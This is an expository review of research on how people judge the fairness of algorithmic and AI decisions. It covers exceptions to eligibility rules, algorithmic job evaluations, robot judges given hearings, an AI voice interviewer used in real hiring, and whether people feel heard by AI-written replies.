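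An official who is free to make exceptions may not make many. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites research from 2001 on bail in the United Kingdom, in which simple decision trees using a few pieces of information accurately reproduced the courts' decisions, so the defendants' other circumstances apparently made little difference. A human who reviews an application may therefore apply much the same criteria as the machine, but less predictably.

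### Writing the exceptions down

Defenders of negotiability can reply that most of these objections apply to secret and personal favours, and that an organisation can publish its exceptions and offer them to everybody. *Legal aid eligibility and court outcomes* (2026) describes a version of this at Legal Aid NSW, an Australian agency that funds lawyers for people who cannot afford them. The agency sets limits on income and assets, but the law allows it to help people who exceed them. The lawyer assigned to the case requests an exception if the applicant's finances meet certain standards, so the applicant does not have to be charming or even know that the exception exists. Another member of staff reviews the request and usually agrees.

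The agency's staff can also use their discretion to refuse someone who passes both tests, if details in the application suggest a lifestyle that the declared income could not support. Human review can therefore hurt an applicant, although people who ask for a human to look beyond the numbers usually expect it to help them.

Karusala and colleagues recommend that agencies make their exceptions known and build them into automated systems, so that applicants don't have to ask whether a deadline can move. They also suggest that a system could request more information when a case is borderline. One of the American housing authorities already wrote to applicants before refusing them over a criminal record, to give them a chance to explain. Few replied, and an official wondered whether the letters had arrived. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) recommends standard templates to make complaints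 and appeals easier, and *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) suggests that caseworkers with legal and statistical knowledge could help people gather evidence for a challenge.

The bank in the earlier example could announce that it will disregard one missed payment in the month of a documented medical emergency. The parent would upload the hospital bill, and a computer could apply the rule without human involvement. A shy parent would do as well as a confident one, because neither would have to plead for an exception.

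The parent could no longer hope for a kinder clerk at one o'clock, which is a loss but hard to call an injustice. The more serious problem is that the rule would not cover emergencies nobody had thought to include. A British participant in the workshops objected that AI "doesn't allow for those things that can't be defined by specifics", and adding more specifics to the rule would not fully meet that objection.

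*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* offers a compromise in which a person follows the rule in most cases but can override it when the data contain errors or the case is unusual. This depends heavily on the person recognising unusual cases. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), which examines advisers who use an algorithm to help college students, calls discretion a "double-edged sword". Advisers can draw out information that the algorithm lacks, but studies in other settings show that people often misjudge when to overrule a machine. If the bank keeps a member of staff for emergencies outside its rule, it will also have to make sure that customers who would never think to ask for an exception can find that person.

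## Job evaluations by algorithm: disrespect or missing information

An employee up for promotion mainly wants their work judged well and, unlike the borrower with a missed payment, seldom needs an exception to the rules. An algorithm might judge that work better than a manager. *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) describes how engineers at Google rejected a proposal to use algorithms for hiring and promotion, even though management had shown that the algorithms were more efficient and just as accurate. The head of the analytics team concluded that the company should "let people make people decisions".

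The engineers may have doubted that a formula could capture what made a colleague valuable. Or they may have thought it disrespectful to judge colleagues by formula, however accurate the result. An employer could address doubts about accuracy by collecting better information, but this would do little for someone who felt disrespected.

Researchers have tried to find out what people object to by describing the same decision to everyone and changing only whether a manager or an algorithm makes it. If people rate the algorithm's decision as less fair, the difference must come from what they believe or feel about algorithms and managers.

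### Assigning a task and judging a worker

Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, used this method in September 2016, a few months after the chores experiment with Baykal. Lee recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept 228 who passed checks on their attention and eligibility. Each read one of four stories, in which either a manager or an algorithm made the decision:

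- Chris works in a factory and gets an assignment to check a machine component, based on how often different components have failed.
- Riley works in a coffee shop and has to come in at a few hours' notice because customer numbers are rising.
- Alex applies for an engineering job along with thousands of others, and the decision-maker picks the best applicants from their résumés and personal statements.
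- Jayln works in a call centre and gets a performance evaluation based on the content and tone of recorded calls.

In Lee's pilot test, 21 other people expected algorithms to be slightly better than managers at assigning and scheduling work, and managers to be better at hiring and evaluation. Participants in the main experiment rated how fair the decision was, how much they trusted the decision-maker, and how the worker would feel, all on scales from 1 to 7 where higher numbers were more favourable.

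| Decision | Fairness: manager | Fairness: algorithm | Trust: manager | Trust: algorithm | Feelings: manager | Feelings: algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work assignment | 6.21 | 5.90 | 5.33 | 5.52 | 4.70 | 4.61 |
| Scheduling | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.29 | 3.07 | 2.86 |
| Hiring | 5.78 | 4.20 | 5.37 | 3.55 | 4.55 | 3.75 |
| Evaluation | 6.11 | 3.39 | 5.00 | 2.48 | 4.39 | 3.23 |

For assignment and scheduling, none of the differences was statistically significant. Fewer than 30 people on average read each version of a story, so Lee could easily have missed a moderate difference. But the gaps for hiring and especially evaluation were much larger. Lee had predicted the opposite for fairness, that people would prefer an algorithm where a manager has the most room for favouritism.

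Many participants explained their ratings by saying that the hiring algorithm would look for keywords and miss an applicant's personality, or anything else that was hard to measure. Others doubted that a computer could judge how Jayln dealt with customers, and one worried that a couple of bad days would lower the score. These complaints were about missing information. But one participant wrote that Alex would feel "like a machine being chosen by a machine", and another called the evaluation of Jayln "disrespectful". Lee concluded that many people find it demeaning for a machine to assess a person, and that they might still feel this way however well the machine performed.

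That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. Lee did not ask participants to rate respect and accuracy separately, and a participant who called the evaluation disrespectful may have done so because they expected the algorithm to misjudge Jayln.

Participants also often called a manager's decision fair because making it was the manager's job, an advantage unrelated to warmth or insight. They mostly judged the algorithm on whether it was unbiased, efficient and capable of the task. In Riley's case, the manager's authority was not enough, and most participants objected to the short notice whether it came from the manager or the algorithm.

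### From numbers to missing context

Newman and colleagues proposed an explanation based mainly on missing information. People believe that an algorithm reduces a person's qualities to numbers (quantification) and therefore expect it to overlook how the facts fit together (decontextualisation). For example, an algorithm might count a saleswoman's poor figures without recognising that she spent half the year training new colleagues. People conclude that the decision rests on incomplete information and so think it less fair. The researchers tested this explanation in four laboratory experiments with 798 participants in total and a field experiment with 1,654.

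They began with the belief that algorithms ignore certain qualities. In one of the laboratory experiments, 199 working adults read that a company was promoting or laying off half its workforce. Either division managers or an algorithm chose the workers, taking into account "a variety of factors". On average, participants rated the fairness of the managers' decisions 4.92 out of 7 and the algorithm's 4.21. The difference did not depend on whether the workers were being promoted or laid off.

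Participants thought that managers and algorithms would pay about equal attention to measurable things such as hours worked and client billing. They expected the algorithm to pay less attention to leadership, attitude and potential (4.53 out of 7, against 5.43 for managers). Yet they guessed that the algorithm used about seven and a half factors on average, and managers about six. They objected to the kind of information the algorithm considered, so giving it more data would probably not satisfy them.

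The field experiment tested whether ignoring such qualities makes a process seem unfair. Newman and colleagues emailed more than 13,000 employees of a large private university, who knew that personnel practices would change but not how. The 1,654 who completed the survey read about a new way of deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. Either a human resources team or an algorithm would make the decisions, using either measurable factors, such as hours worked and projects completed, or qualities such as leadership and potential for growth. The university did not introduce any of these systems, so the employees were reacting to a description.

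Employees rated the algorithm as less fair than the team (3.35 versus 3.52) and the measurable factors as less fair than the qualities (3.30 versus 3.58). Using the algorithm or the measurable factors also slightly reduced employees' reported attachment to the university. Because the researchers randomly varied the factors as well as the decision-maker, this is good evidence that relying on numbers makes a process seem less fair, even when people make the decision. Newman and colleagues cite research from 2003 in which job candidates disliked structured recruitment that made them feel like "a number".

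The effects were small, though. Replacing the team with an algorithm lowered ratings by 0.17 of a point on a seven-point scale, compared with the 2.72 points that separated Jayln's manager from the call centre's algorithm. Part of the reason may be that the university's employees already rated the human team below the middle of the scale, at 3.52, so their ratings had less room to fall.

The algorithm's disadvantage remained even when employees read that it would consider leadership and potential. Newman and colleagues suggest that people do not believe an algorithm can interpret such qualities in context. But employees might also have disliked being assessed by an algorithm for reasons unrelated to information, and this experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

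### Reduced to a number

To examine context more directly, Newman and colleagues gave 197 students a detailed description of a performance review for sales staff. The reviewer would consider sales, customer surveys, help given to colleagues and several other factors. Employees would also record a video about their achievements and difficulties, so they could put their figures in context. The video would give them something close to voice, although without a conversation.

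Students still rated the review as less fair when an algorithm conducted it (3.87, against 4.35 for a manager). They agreed more strongly that the algorithm would reduce them to a number and lose information about them, and they were less confident that it would put the facts in context. Newman and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect runs through another. The results fitted the proposed chain. People who felt the process quantified them also thought it ignored context, and those who thought so rated it as less fair.

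A mediation analysis cannot establish that the beliefs came in this order. The researchers randomly assigned the reviewer, but they measured the students' beliefs about numbers and context rather than manipulating them. A student who instinctively disliked the algorithm could have marked it down on every question.

The scale that Newman and colleagues used for quantification also combines the two objections that we would like to separate. Its average includes answers to both "I think some information about my performance would be lost", which is about information, and "I feel like this evaluation process would just reduce me to a number", which comes close to what Haslam calls mechanistic dehumanisation.

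In their last experiment, 213 students spent eight minutes preparing to record a video interview, which they believed might lead to job opportunities. They then rated the evaluation process. Afterwards, the researchers told them there was a technical fault, and recorded nobody. Some students had read only that an algorithm or a human would score their answers. Others had also read what the evaluator would look for, such as insightful ideas, facial expressions and tone of voice.

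The extra detail made the human evaluation seem fairer, but not the algorithmic one. This supports the idea that people doubt whether an algorithm can properly use information even when it has it. Without the detail, when the evaluator was anonymous and the criteria were unknown, students did not rate the human as significantly fairer than the algorithm.

Newman and colleagues did not measure respect in any of their experiments. They argue that accuracy is a more plausible concern than respect because most participants were onlookers, or had no strong ties to the organisation, so they had little reason to feel disrespected. They also acknowledge that refusing someone a promotion without considering all the relevant facts would probably feel disrespectful in itself.

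### A manager who can change the bonus by 10%

If people object to algorithms for ignoring context, adding a person who knows the context might help. In another experiment, Newman and colleagues told 189 people about a company deciding its annual bonuses. In one version, an algorithm set each bonus and the human resources team could raise or lower it by up to 10%. In another, the team set the bonuses and could consult an algorithm. The other versions used only the algorithm or only the team.

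Participants rated the two processes led by an algorithm as less fair than the two led by people. Newman and colleagues conclude that limited power to adjust an algorithm's decisions does not make the algorithm seem fair, and that fairness requires "a high level of human discretion". The experiment supports the broader claim that perceived fairness depends on whether a person or an algorithm leads the process. But the researchers did not report a direct comparison between the algorithm alone and the algorithm with adjustments, and each group had fewer than 50 people, so the adjustments could have made some difference that the experiment did not detect.

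*Applicants’ Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-driven Hiring Procedures* (Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in four Mechanical Turk studies in which participants played job applicants. They thought screening led by an algorithm was less fair than screening by a human, with or without an algorithm's help. The difference remained when the outcome was favourable, so resentment at being rejected does not fully explain it.

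Lavanchy and colleagues found that participants did not expect an algorithm to recognise their uniqueness, and suggest this as a reason for the lower ratings. Applicants might want their uniqueness recognised because an unusual career could be evidence of the skills the job requires, or because people dislike being interchangeable. The fairness ratings do not show which reason mattered more, since the researchers left out interactional justice because participants never dealt with a recruiter.

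### Measuring respect

In *What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver*, Chun, De Cremer and colleagues (2024) did measure respect. They asked whether people who disliked algorithmic evaluations thought them biased or disrespectful, using statements adapted from Colquitt's scales, such as "The evaluation treats me with respect" and "The evaluation is free of bias". The table gives the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, from three of their four studies.

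| Situation | Respect: human | Respect: AI | Freedom from bias: human | Freedom from bias: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent job interviews, either by a human over Zoom or by an AI (197 people) | 4.61 | 3.91 | 4.39 | 3.88 |
| Job interviews that had involved both (195 people) | 4.30 | 3.80 | 3.96 | 3.68 |
| Imagined performance report at a bank (403 people) | 3.53 | 2.59 | 3.48 | 3.23 |

Unlike most other experiments on this subject, the interview studies asked participants to recall real events. But people interviewed by an AI might have applied to different kinds of companies from those interviewed by a human. Chun and colleagues allowed for differences in pay, interview length and job offers. They then recruited people whose interviews had involved both kinds of evaluator and asked each person to describe one of the two, chosen at random. Since everyone in this group had experienced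 both, differences between applicants could not easily explain the result.

In both interview studies, AI evaluations still seemed less respectful after the researchers controlled for perceived bias, but the difference in perceived bias disappeared after they controlled for respect. Respect therefore seems to be distinct from a lack of bias, although the statistics overstate the distinction. In the first study, the two ratings were strongly correlated (0.74), and participants' answers about respect were slightly more consistent with one another than their answers about bias, which favours respect in this kind of comparison. The results for the imagined performance report are more convincing because the gap in respect was nearly four times the gap in bias.

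These results do not distinguish feeling disrespected from thinking the assessment is inaccurate, because an unbiased assessment can still be wrong. A call centre that ranked its staff only by how many calls they finished would treat everyone alike, but it would underrate someone who patiently handled the most difficult customers. That person might rate the system as unbiased but find it disrespectful because it overlooked the quality of their work.

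In their fourth study, Chun and colleagues traced the disrespect to a lack of individualised consideration. Participants felt that an AI treated them with less respect because they thought it would not properly consider their particular characteristics. Newman and colleagues found almost the same belief, which they call decontextualisation, but they asked about fairness rather than respect.

The disrespect and missing-information explanations can therefore overlap. When a manager ignores half of someone's work, the review is both inaccurate and insulting. To find out whether the insult depends on the inaccuracy, researchers could convince participants that an algorithm had considered everything relevant and reached the right answer, then ask how respectful the evaluation was. If participants no longer found it disrespectful, better information would be enough to resolve the complaint.

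### Identical mistakes

An experiment at the University of Toronto came closer to this by letting participants see how well the assessor performed. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed people profiles of loan applicants, each with an assessment of whether the applicant would repay. They attributed the assessments to either a statistical model or a human analyst. In some versions, the assessments were biased against women. Although the study was about lending, its design matters here because the model and the analyst made exactly the same predictions and mistakes.

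Participants still rated the model's assessments as less accurate, less fair and harder to interpret than the analyst's. The difference appeared after they saw just one mistake, and it grew when the mistakes were biased. In their written comments, they were also more likely to praise the analyst than the model for predictions they considered fair and accurate.

This complicates the idea that people find algorithms unfair because they think them inaccurate. Mok and colleagues gave participants the same evidence of accuracy for the model and the analyst, and participants still thought the model was less accurate. Some may have excused the analyst's mistakes as understandable lapses, much as respondents in the RAND experiment seemed to forgive human recruiters for possible errors. Others may have disliked the model first and then doubted its accuracy. Lavanchy and colleagues cite psychological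 research in which people who feel that a process violates their moral convictions look for flaws in it to justify being upset. People who complain about missing information may sometimes be objecting to being judged by a machine and giving a reason that sounds more acceptable.

The result shows that people's ratings of accuracy depend on who made the assessment, so researchers cannot treat those ratings as a neutral measure of what people think about the information. Accuracy may still be important to people.

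### Dehumanisation at work

A manager can be rude to someone while still treating them as fully human, so questions about respect do not quite measure dehumanisation. *Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees* examines more directly the feeling that an employer dehumanises its staff. Older employees' perception that algorithms evaluated them was related to their job satisfaction, and feeling dehumanised accounted for this relationship far better than workload did.

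Cutting hours would therefore probably not address the problem. But the study was not an experiment, and unhappy employees may describe both their evaluations and their employers more harshly. The paper recommends clear explanations, human oversight of important decisions, and ways for workers to contest their scores, but it did not test whether any of these would help.

### When people expect prejudice

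An applicant who expects a manager to be prejudiced has a good reason to prefer an algorithm, and may find it an improvement to be treated as interchangeable with everyone else. Lavanchy and colleagues cite growing evidence that people see algorithms' recommendations as less discriminatory than humans'. One of Lee's participants thought that a carefully designed hiring algorithm could help remove prejudice about race, gender or sexuality. Another feared the opposite, because a name can suggest someone's ethnicity and a graduation date can suggest their age.

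If expecting discrimination strongly affected people's preferences, women and members of ethnic minorities might be less hostile to algorithms. Newman and colleagues checked for this in four of their five experiments and found no such difference. The university experiment is the most informative, since two-thirds of its participants were women and more than half were not white. But gender and ethnicity are only rough guides to what someone expects. A woman applying to a department run by women may not fear discrimination, while a white man of 60 may be sure he will face it because of his age. A better test would ask people what treatment they expected, or give them evidence about a particular manager.

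Mok and colleagues did give people such evidence. When the human analyst was biased against women and the model was not, participants rated the two similarly. The analyst's visible bias thus removed the usual advantage of being human, but it did not put the unbiased model ahead. When both were biased, participants judged the model more harshly.

People do not always assume that algorithms are impartial, either. In the three studies by Chun and colleagues described above, participants rated the AI as more biased than the human evaluators. They may have been thinking of cases such as Amazon's recruitment algorithm, whose rankings of candidates were biased by gender. Employers that want to promote an algorithm as a remedy for prejudice may therefore need to persuade applicants that it works. In *How to Improve Fairness Perceptions of AI in Hiring*, Hunkenschroer and Lütge (2021) describe how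 employers position AI in the hiring process, and what they make applicants aware of, as crucial.

Some people prefer a machine for reasons other than prejudice. In *Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?*, college students thought AI grading was fairer than grading by teachers because they considered AI more transparent. In the video interviews, by contrast, describing the criteria improved ratings only for human evaluators. This may be because students are used to marking schemes and can imagine a computer following one, whereas few people know how much a good facial expression counts in a job interview. If so, people's objections may depend partly on whether they think the work has a right answer. For example, a student who would let a computer mark a multiple-choice test might still want a teacher to read an essay.

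## Automated judges and interviewers: when the machine gives a hearing

The algorithms in the experiments on promotions, bonuses and hiring mostly judged people from records, with little or no conversation. People may have disliked them because workers had no chance to speak, and letting workers speak to the machine before it decides could resolve that complaint. Or people may have wanted a human to listen, which a machine could not provide. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by giving people a hearing before a machine.

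### John Smith loses his case

Three law professors tried this with fictional court cases. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked Americans to read one of three stories about a 25-year-old called John Smith:

- John pays $2,500 for a camera, finds a smudge on the lens and takes the shop to arbitration for a refund. The case turns on whether the smudge exists and whether it discolours his photographs.
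- Police find four pounds of marijuana in John's car, and he asks for bail. The decision depends on whether he is likely to flee or to commit another offence before his trial.
- John waves a gun during a bank robbery, and the teller dies of a heart attack. He pleads guilty to manslaughter and asks for a lighter sentence, which could be anything from five to 15 years.

John always loses. He gets no refund, no bail or the full 15 years.

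The researchers varied three other details independently. The judge was either a human or an algorithm, and the story described either one as highly competent. John either had a hearing or did not. At the algorithm's hearing, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, which the story said let the algorithm evaluate his "credibility and emotions". The decision was either interpretable, meaning that anyone could follow it through a flowchart and see how much each factor counted, or too complex to describe in simple terms.

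The first experiment, in September 2020, had 1,710 participants. The second, in March 2021, had 5,086 and used only the bail story. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human judge in the first experiment and 0.58 points lower in the second. A hearing and an interpretable decision each raised the ratings by about 0.3 points in both experiments.

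Those averages don't fully show how much a hearing helps each kind of judge. The table gives the ratings from the second experiment, calculated from the regression that Chen and colleagues report.

| Judge | No hearing | Hearing | Gain from the hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.59 | 4.95 | 0.36 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 | 0.23 |

When neither held a hearing, participants rated an algorithm as less fair than a human judge. Adding a hearing before the algorithm closed a little under half of that gap. When the algorithm held a hearing and gave an interpretable decision, participants rated it about as fair as a human judge who did neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting".

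The comparison favours the algorithm, because defendants in many courts already have a hearing before a human. When both gave hearings, the human judge still scored 0.65 of a point higher. The offsetting effect is more relevant to a bank or benefits agency that refuses people by letter without speaking to them.

Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between the value of a hearing before a human and one before an algorithm. But the algorithm's hearing added less in both experiments (0.13 compared with 0.47 in the first), so it is plausible that people value a machine's hearing somewhat less. About a fifth of participants misremembered whether John had been given a chance to speak, so both kinds of hearing may matter more to people who notice them.

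### Why the human judge seemed fairer

To explain the gap, the researchers asked participants four more questions about the judge and ran a mediation analysis like the one in Newman and colleagues' study of performance reviews.

| What participants rated | Share of the gap it accounted for |
|---|---|
| How often the judge's decisions are correct | 29.3% |
| Whether the judge considered all the relevant facts | 27.3% |
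| Whether the judge understood John's perspective | 12.0% |
| Whether John felt he had a good opportunity to voice his arguments | 2.0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the human judge's advantage comes more from "hard" factors, such as accuracy, than from "soft" ones, such as understanding. If so, algorithms that proved more accurate than judges could eventually seem just as fair.

The 2% figure means that the human judge's advantage did not come from a belief that John had more opportunity to speak. This is unsurprising, because the story stated whether he had a hearing, in similar wording for both judges. Voice still mattered to participants, since a hearing raised their ratings.

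Hard and soft factors are also difficult to separate. A judge who considers all the relevant facts gives something close to individualised consideration, and Chun and colleagues traced feelings of disrespect to its absence. It is also unclear whether better evidence of accuracy would close the gap, because the stories already described the algorithm as highly accurate and participants still doubted it, as people did in Mok and colleagues' loan experiment. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis depends on a strong assumption they cannot test, and the four factors together leave almost 30% of the gap unexplained.

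If people mainly missed human understanding, the gap should be widest in the manslaughter case, where the judge weighs John's character and the stress he was under, and narrowest in the refund case over a smudged lens. The gap was 0.35 for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the manslaughter sentence. That order fits, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. Participants were also judging John's treatment, not their own, and someone facing 15 years in prison might care much more about who was listening.

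Four years later, the same three researchers and two colleagues studied cases in which a judge consults an algorithm but makes the final decision. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, report two experiments with 7,651 participants, again on sentencing, bail and arbitration. According to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a notice of a talk about the research, the judge reviewed the case thoroughly in some versions and briefly in others. Adding the judge eliminated the fairness gap even when the judge did very little. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants, but not in every group.

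This result is hard to reconcile with the emphasis on accuracy and thoroughness, since someone who fears that an algorithm will overlook important facts should not be much reassured by a judge who barely looks at the file. Perhaps people want a person to take responsibility for the decision, or perhaps they assume that a judge with the final say would notice anything seriously wrong. Either way, a court could apparently restore its reputation for fairness with a very cursory review. The result also contrasts with the low ratings for adjustable bonuses in Newman and colleagues' experiment, but those managers could alter the algorithm's figure only slightly, whereas the judge could reject its recommendation.

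### A call from Anna

The participants in these experiments had no case of their own, whereas Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied people applying for real jobs. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025 the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible for the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 13,557 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter and 40,103 to one with an AI voice agent called Anna. The remaining 13,396 could choose between the two.

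Anna combined speech recognition, a language model that composed the questions and replies, and a synthetic voice. The human recruiters and the AI used the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics, from the applicant's commute to their career goals. Both could adapt their follow-up questions to the answers. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. At the start of the call, Anna told applicants that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the hiring decision.

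The recruiters made every decision. They had a transcript and a recording of the conversation, and the applicant's scores on a language and reasoning test. The experiment replaced only the interviewer, so it cannot show how applicants would feel about being rejected by a machine.

| Share of all applicants in the group who... | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
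| received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| were still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

In absolute terms, the AI interviews led to about one extra offer for every hundred applicants. When the researchers asked the firm's recruiters to predict the results, 36% thought that applicants interviewed by the AI would get fewer offers, and only 15% thought they would get more. The September revision of the paper (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) adds that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

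This may be partly because the AI let applicants say more about themselves. Its interviews covered 6.8 topics on average, compared with 5.5 for the recruiters, who more often ended a conversation early because the applicant failed some requirement. Recruiters then scored the AI's interviews somewhat higher than their own, mainly by giving medium scores instead of low ones. When deciding whom to hire, they also relied less on the scores from the AI's interviews and more on the language test, so they did not treat those interviews as a perfect substitute for their own.

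The AI gave applicants more voice in the limited sense that someone who gets through the whole list of topics has more opportunity to state their case than someone whose recruiter ends the call after three questions. But applicants asked the AI fewer questions than they asked the recruiters, and a conversation is less like a hearing, where a person can raise whatever they think important, when one side asks nearly all the questions.

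### How applicants felt about it

The firm sent a survey to 19,200 applicants, and 2,764 completed it. Respondents rated the AI and human interviews similarly for fairness and for how much they felt the interviewer valued their time, but they found the AI significantly less natural. About 3% of those interviewed by the AI reported feeling discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 6% of those interviewed by a human. Only a few dozen people reported this in total, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Among applicants who wrote comments, 71% of those in the AI group were positive, compared with 52% in the human group.

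These answers suggest that people do not always feel slighted when a machine listens to them. But they may make the AI look somewhat better than it was, because only 14% of the people invited completed the survey, and those who disliked the interview most may not have responded. About 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant refused to continue talking to an AI, and another 7% ran into technical problems. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* notes that recruiters also took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews.

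Applicants had been less comfortable with older systems. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, reports that studies from 2019 and 2020 found differences between highly automated interviews and ordinary ones in how fair they seemed and in how much control and social presence people felt. The review mentions two-way communication as a possible reason. Newman and colleagues' students, for example, prepared to talk to a camera that would not have answered. A voice agent that responds to what applicants say gives them some evidence that their answers are being taken in, even if no person is on the line.

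### Seventy-eight per cent chose the AI

Of the applicants who could choose their interviewer and did so, 78% picked the AI. Jabarian and Henkel suggest that convenience was a major reason, so the choice may not have been a rejection of the human touch. The AI could interview people at any time, including immediately, while a recruiter had to find a slot. Applicants who did not answer the written invitation also got a call from the AI, which explained how it worked before asking them to choose. Some of them may well have picked the AI because they were already on the phone with it and could do the interview then.

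Some applicants came to a recruitment office in person, where a recruiter asked whether they preferred an AI or a human interviewer. Even though they had already made the journey, 69% chose the AI, compared with 82% of those who applied remotely. Convenience could still have influenced them if there was a queue, but most evidently did not feel strongly enough about talking to a person to insist on it.

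The applicants also knew that a person would make the decision. Someone who doesn't mind telling a machine about their work experience when a recruiter will listen to the recording may mind very much if nobody will. Views about technology also played a part. Among those who expected AI to benefit them at work, 77% chose the AI, but so did 65% of those who expected it to harm them.

The applicants who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores, averaging 3.14 out of 6 in the language test, compared with 3.37 for those who chose a human. They may have found a machine less intimidating, although the scores cannot show this. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* reports on a follow-up study at the same firm, which found that offering the choice helped firms and highly skilled applicants but left less experienced applicants worse off than when the firm assigned an interviewer.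 An opt-out can therefore harm some of the people it is supposed to protect, if recruiters or firms infer something about applicants from whether they use it.

The findings come from one firm, and the jobs mostly involved talking to strangers on the phone. The firm had no role in the analysis, but after the study ended Jabarian became its chief AI economist, an unpaid advisory post.

### The same words under two labels

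Anna's applicants always knew they were talking to an AI. To measure the effect of that knowledge, researchers have to separate it from the quality of the conversation, because people and machines also say different things. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) did this with written replies. Each participant received a reply from either a person or an AI, and the researchers told them, sometimes falsely, which had written it.

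This arrangement allows two comparisons. If participants believe that people wrote all the replies, any difference between the human and AI replies must come from the words. Any difference that appears when only the label changes must come from what participants believe about the author.

The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, and the AI was better at detecting their emotions. But people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. According to a summary of the experiment in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the two effects roughly cancelled out when the replies were labelled accurately, and people felt about equally heard by the AI and by humans.

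Another experiment gave every participant a reply written by AI and randomly attributed it to a person or a machine. Participants found the reply more empathetic when they thought a person had written it. The more they suspected that this person had used AI to edit it, the less empathetic they found it, as *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* explains.

A label effect like this means that people value a human reply partly for something other than its content, and Lind and Tyler's relational account offers a reason. Someone who reads about another person's trouble has spent time on it, which suggests that the person in trouble matters to somebody. A machine can produce the same sentences for a million people at once, so its attention is little evidence of anyone's standing. The suspicion of AI editing fits this explanation, because someone who let a machine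 do the writing may have spent very little time on the reply.

But the label may also lower people's opinion of the words themselves, since participants who think machines do not understand feelings may find the same sentence hollow. In a trial of a chatbot for coping with stress, *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* quotes one user who found its "mimicking empathy" annoying. Another could tell it was a bot but felt that it was "trying to be understanding". The label effect could fade as people get used to machines if it comes mostly from a low opinion of them, but better software will not remove it if it reflects the value of another person's time.

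The results also give companies a reason to deceive their customers. People felt most heard when they received an AI's reply and thought a person had written it. A company could therefore improve its ratings by having a language model answer complaints and signing the replies with an employee's name, and customers would be grateful for personal attention they hadn't received.

Feeling heard about a personal problem is different from getting a hearing about a loan. The people in these experiments wanted understanding, and the author of the reply had no power over them. A refused borrower wants the listener to do something and may be irritated by warm words from someone who cannot help. People also seem to want different listeners for different purposes. They tend to choose a human when they want empathy, even though they rate the AI's empathy more highly, whereas most of the Philippine applicants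 chose the AI for a job interview.

### Can anyone talk a machine round?

The assumption in the 2019 workshops that machines cannot negotiate was right about the credit scoring systems of the time, but it no longer holds for every automated system. A scoring model has a fixed list of inputs, and if "child in hospital" is not on the list, the applicant has nowhere to put it. A language model can accept that information in the applicant's own words and take it into account, even if its designers never thought of it.

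An automated system that can respond to arguments may still respond to them badly. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) considers what the law requires of anyone who hears a case. Decision-makers must let the parties put their arguments and be open to persuasion, but they must also exercise their own judgement and not merely pass on whatever the parties say. A system that never changes its decision is not open to persuasion, while one that gives way to anybody who argues confidently is not exercising judgement, and would favour the same people who already do well with human officials. Cheap writing tools could spread this advantage more widely, but persuasive letters would then be even weaker evidence of who had a good case.

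Language models can also be inconsistent. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) compares two ways of screening résumés with AI. In one, a language model judges the résumé in a single step. In the other, a software agent acting for the candidate exchanges messages with an agent acting for the employer, which roughly imitates arguing one's case. The two methods passed a similar number of applications, but not the same ones. Some applications that passed under one method failed when the researchers repeated the process.

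Such a system might therefore give the same applicant different answers on different tries. That would restore the second chance that some workshop participants valued, but also its arbitrariness. But the résumés were artificial and no jobs were at stake, so the experiment cannot show which method was fairer or more accurate.

Studies in which a language model hears a real person's appeal and has the power to grant it still seem rare. The nearest cases cover only part of that process. Jabarian and Henkel mention a 2025 study of debt collection in which AI callers were less effective than humans at persuading people. Because the AI was making the request rather than deciding whether to grant one, the study does not show whether an AI would give a debtor more time, or whether the debtor would feel better treated if it did.

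An organisation can limit what its software is allowed to grant, so "willingness" may be the wrong word. Anna could adapt its next question to an answer but could not offer anyone a job. A bank could install a system that discusses a customer's hardship fluently and sympathetically for half an hour, then applies the same cut-off as before. The rigidity would then come from the bank's policy rather than a limitation of the machine.

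### A hearing that cannot change the rules

Critics suspect that most automated hearings will be hearings in appearance only. The Nation (2026) argues that robot judges are only an attempt to make people feel fairly treated, because they compute instead of deliberating and so cannot really listen to an argument. Whether computing could ever count as deliberating is a philosophical dispute, but a court or a bank can ask the more practical question of whether anything the person might truthfully have said could have changed the result.

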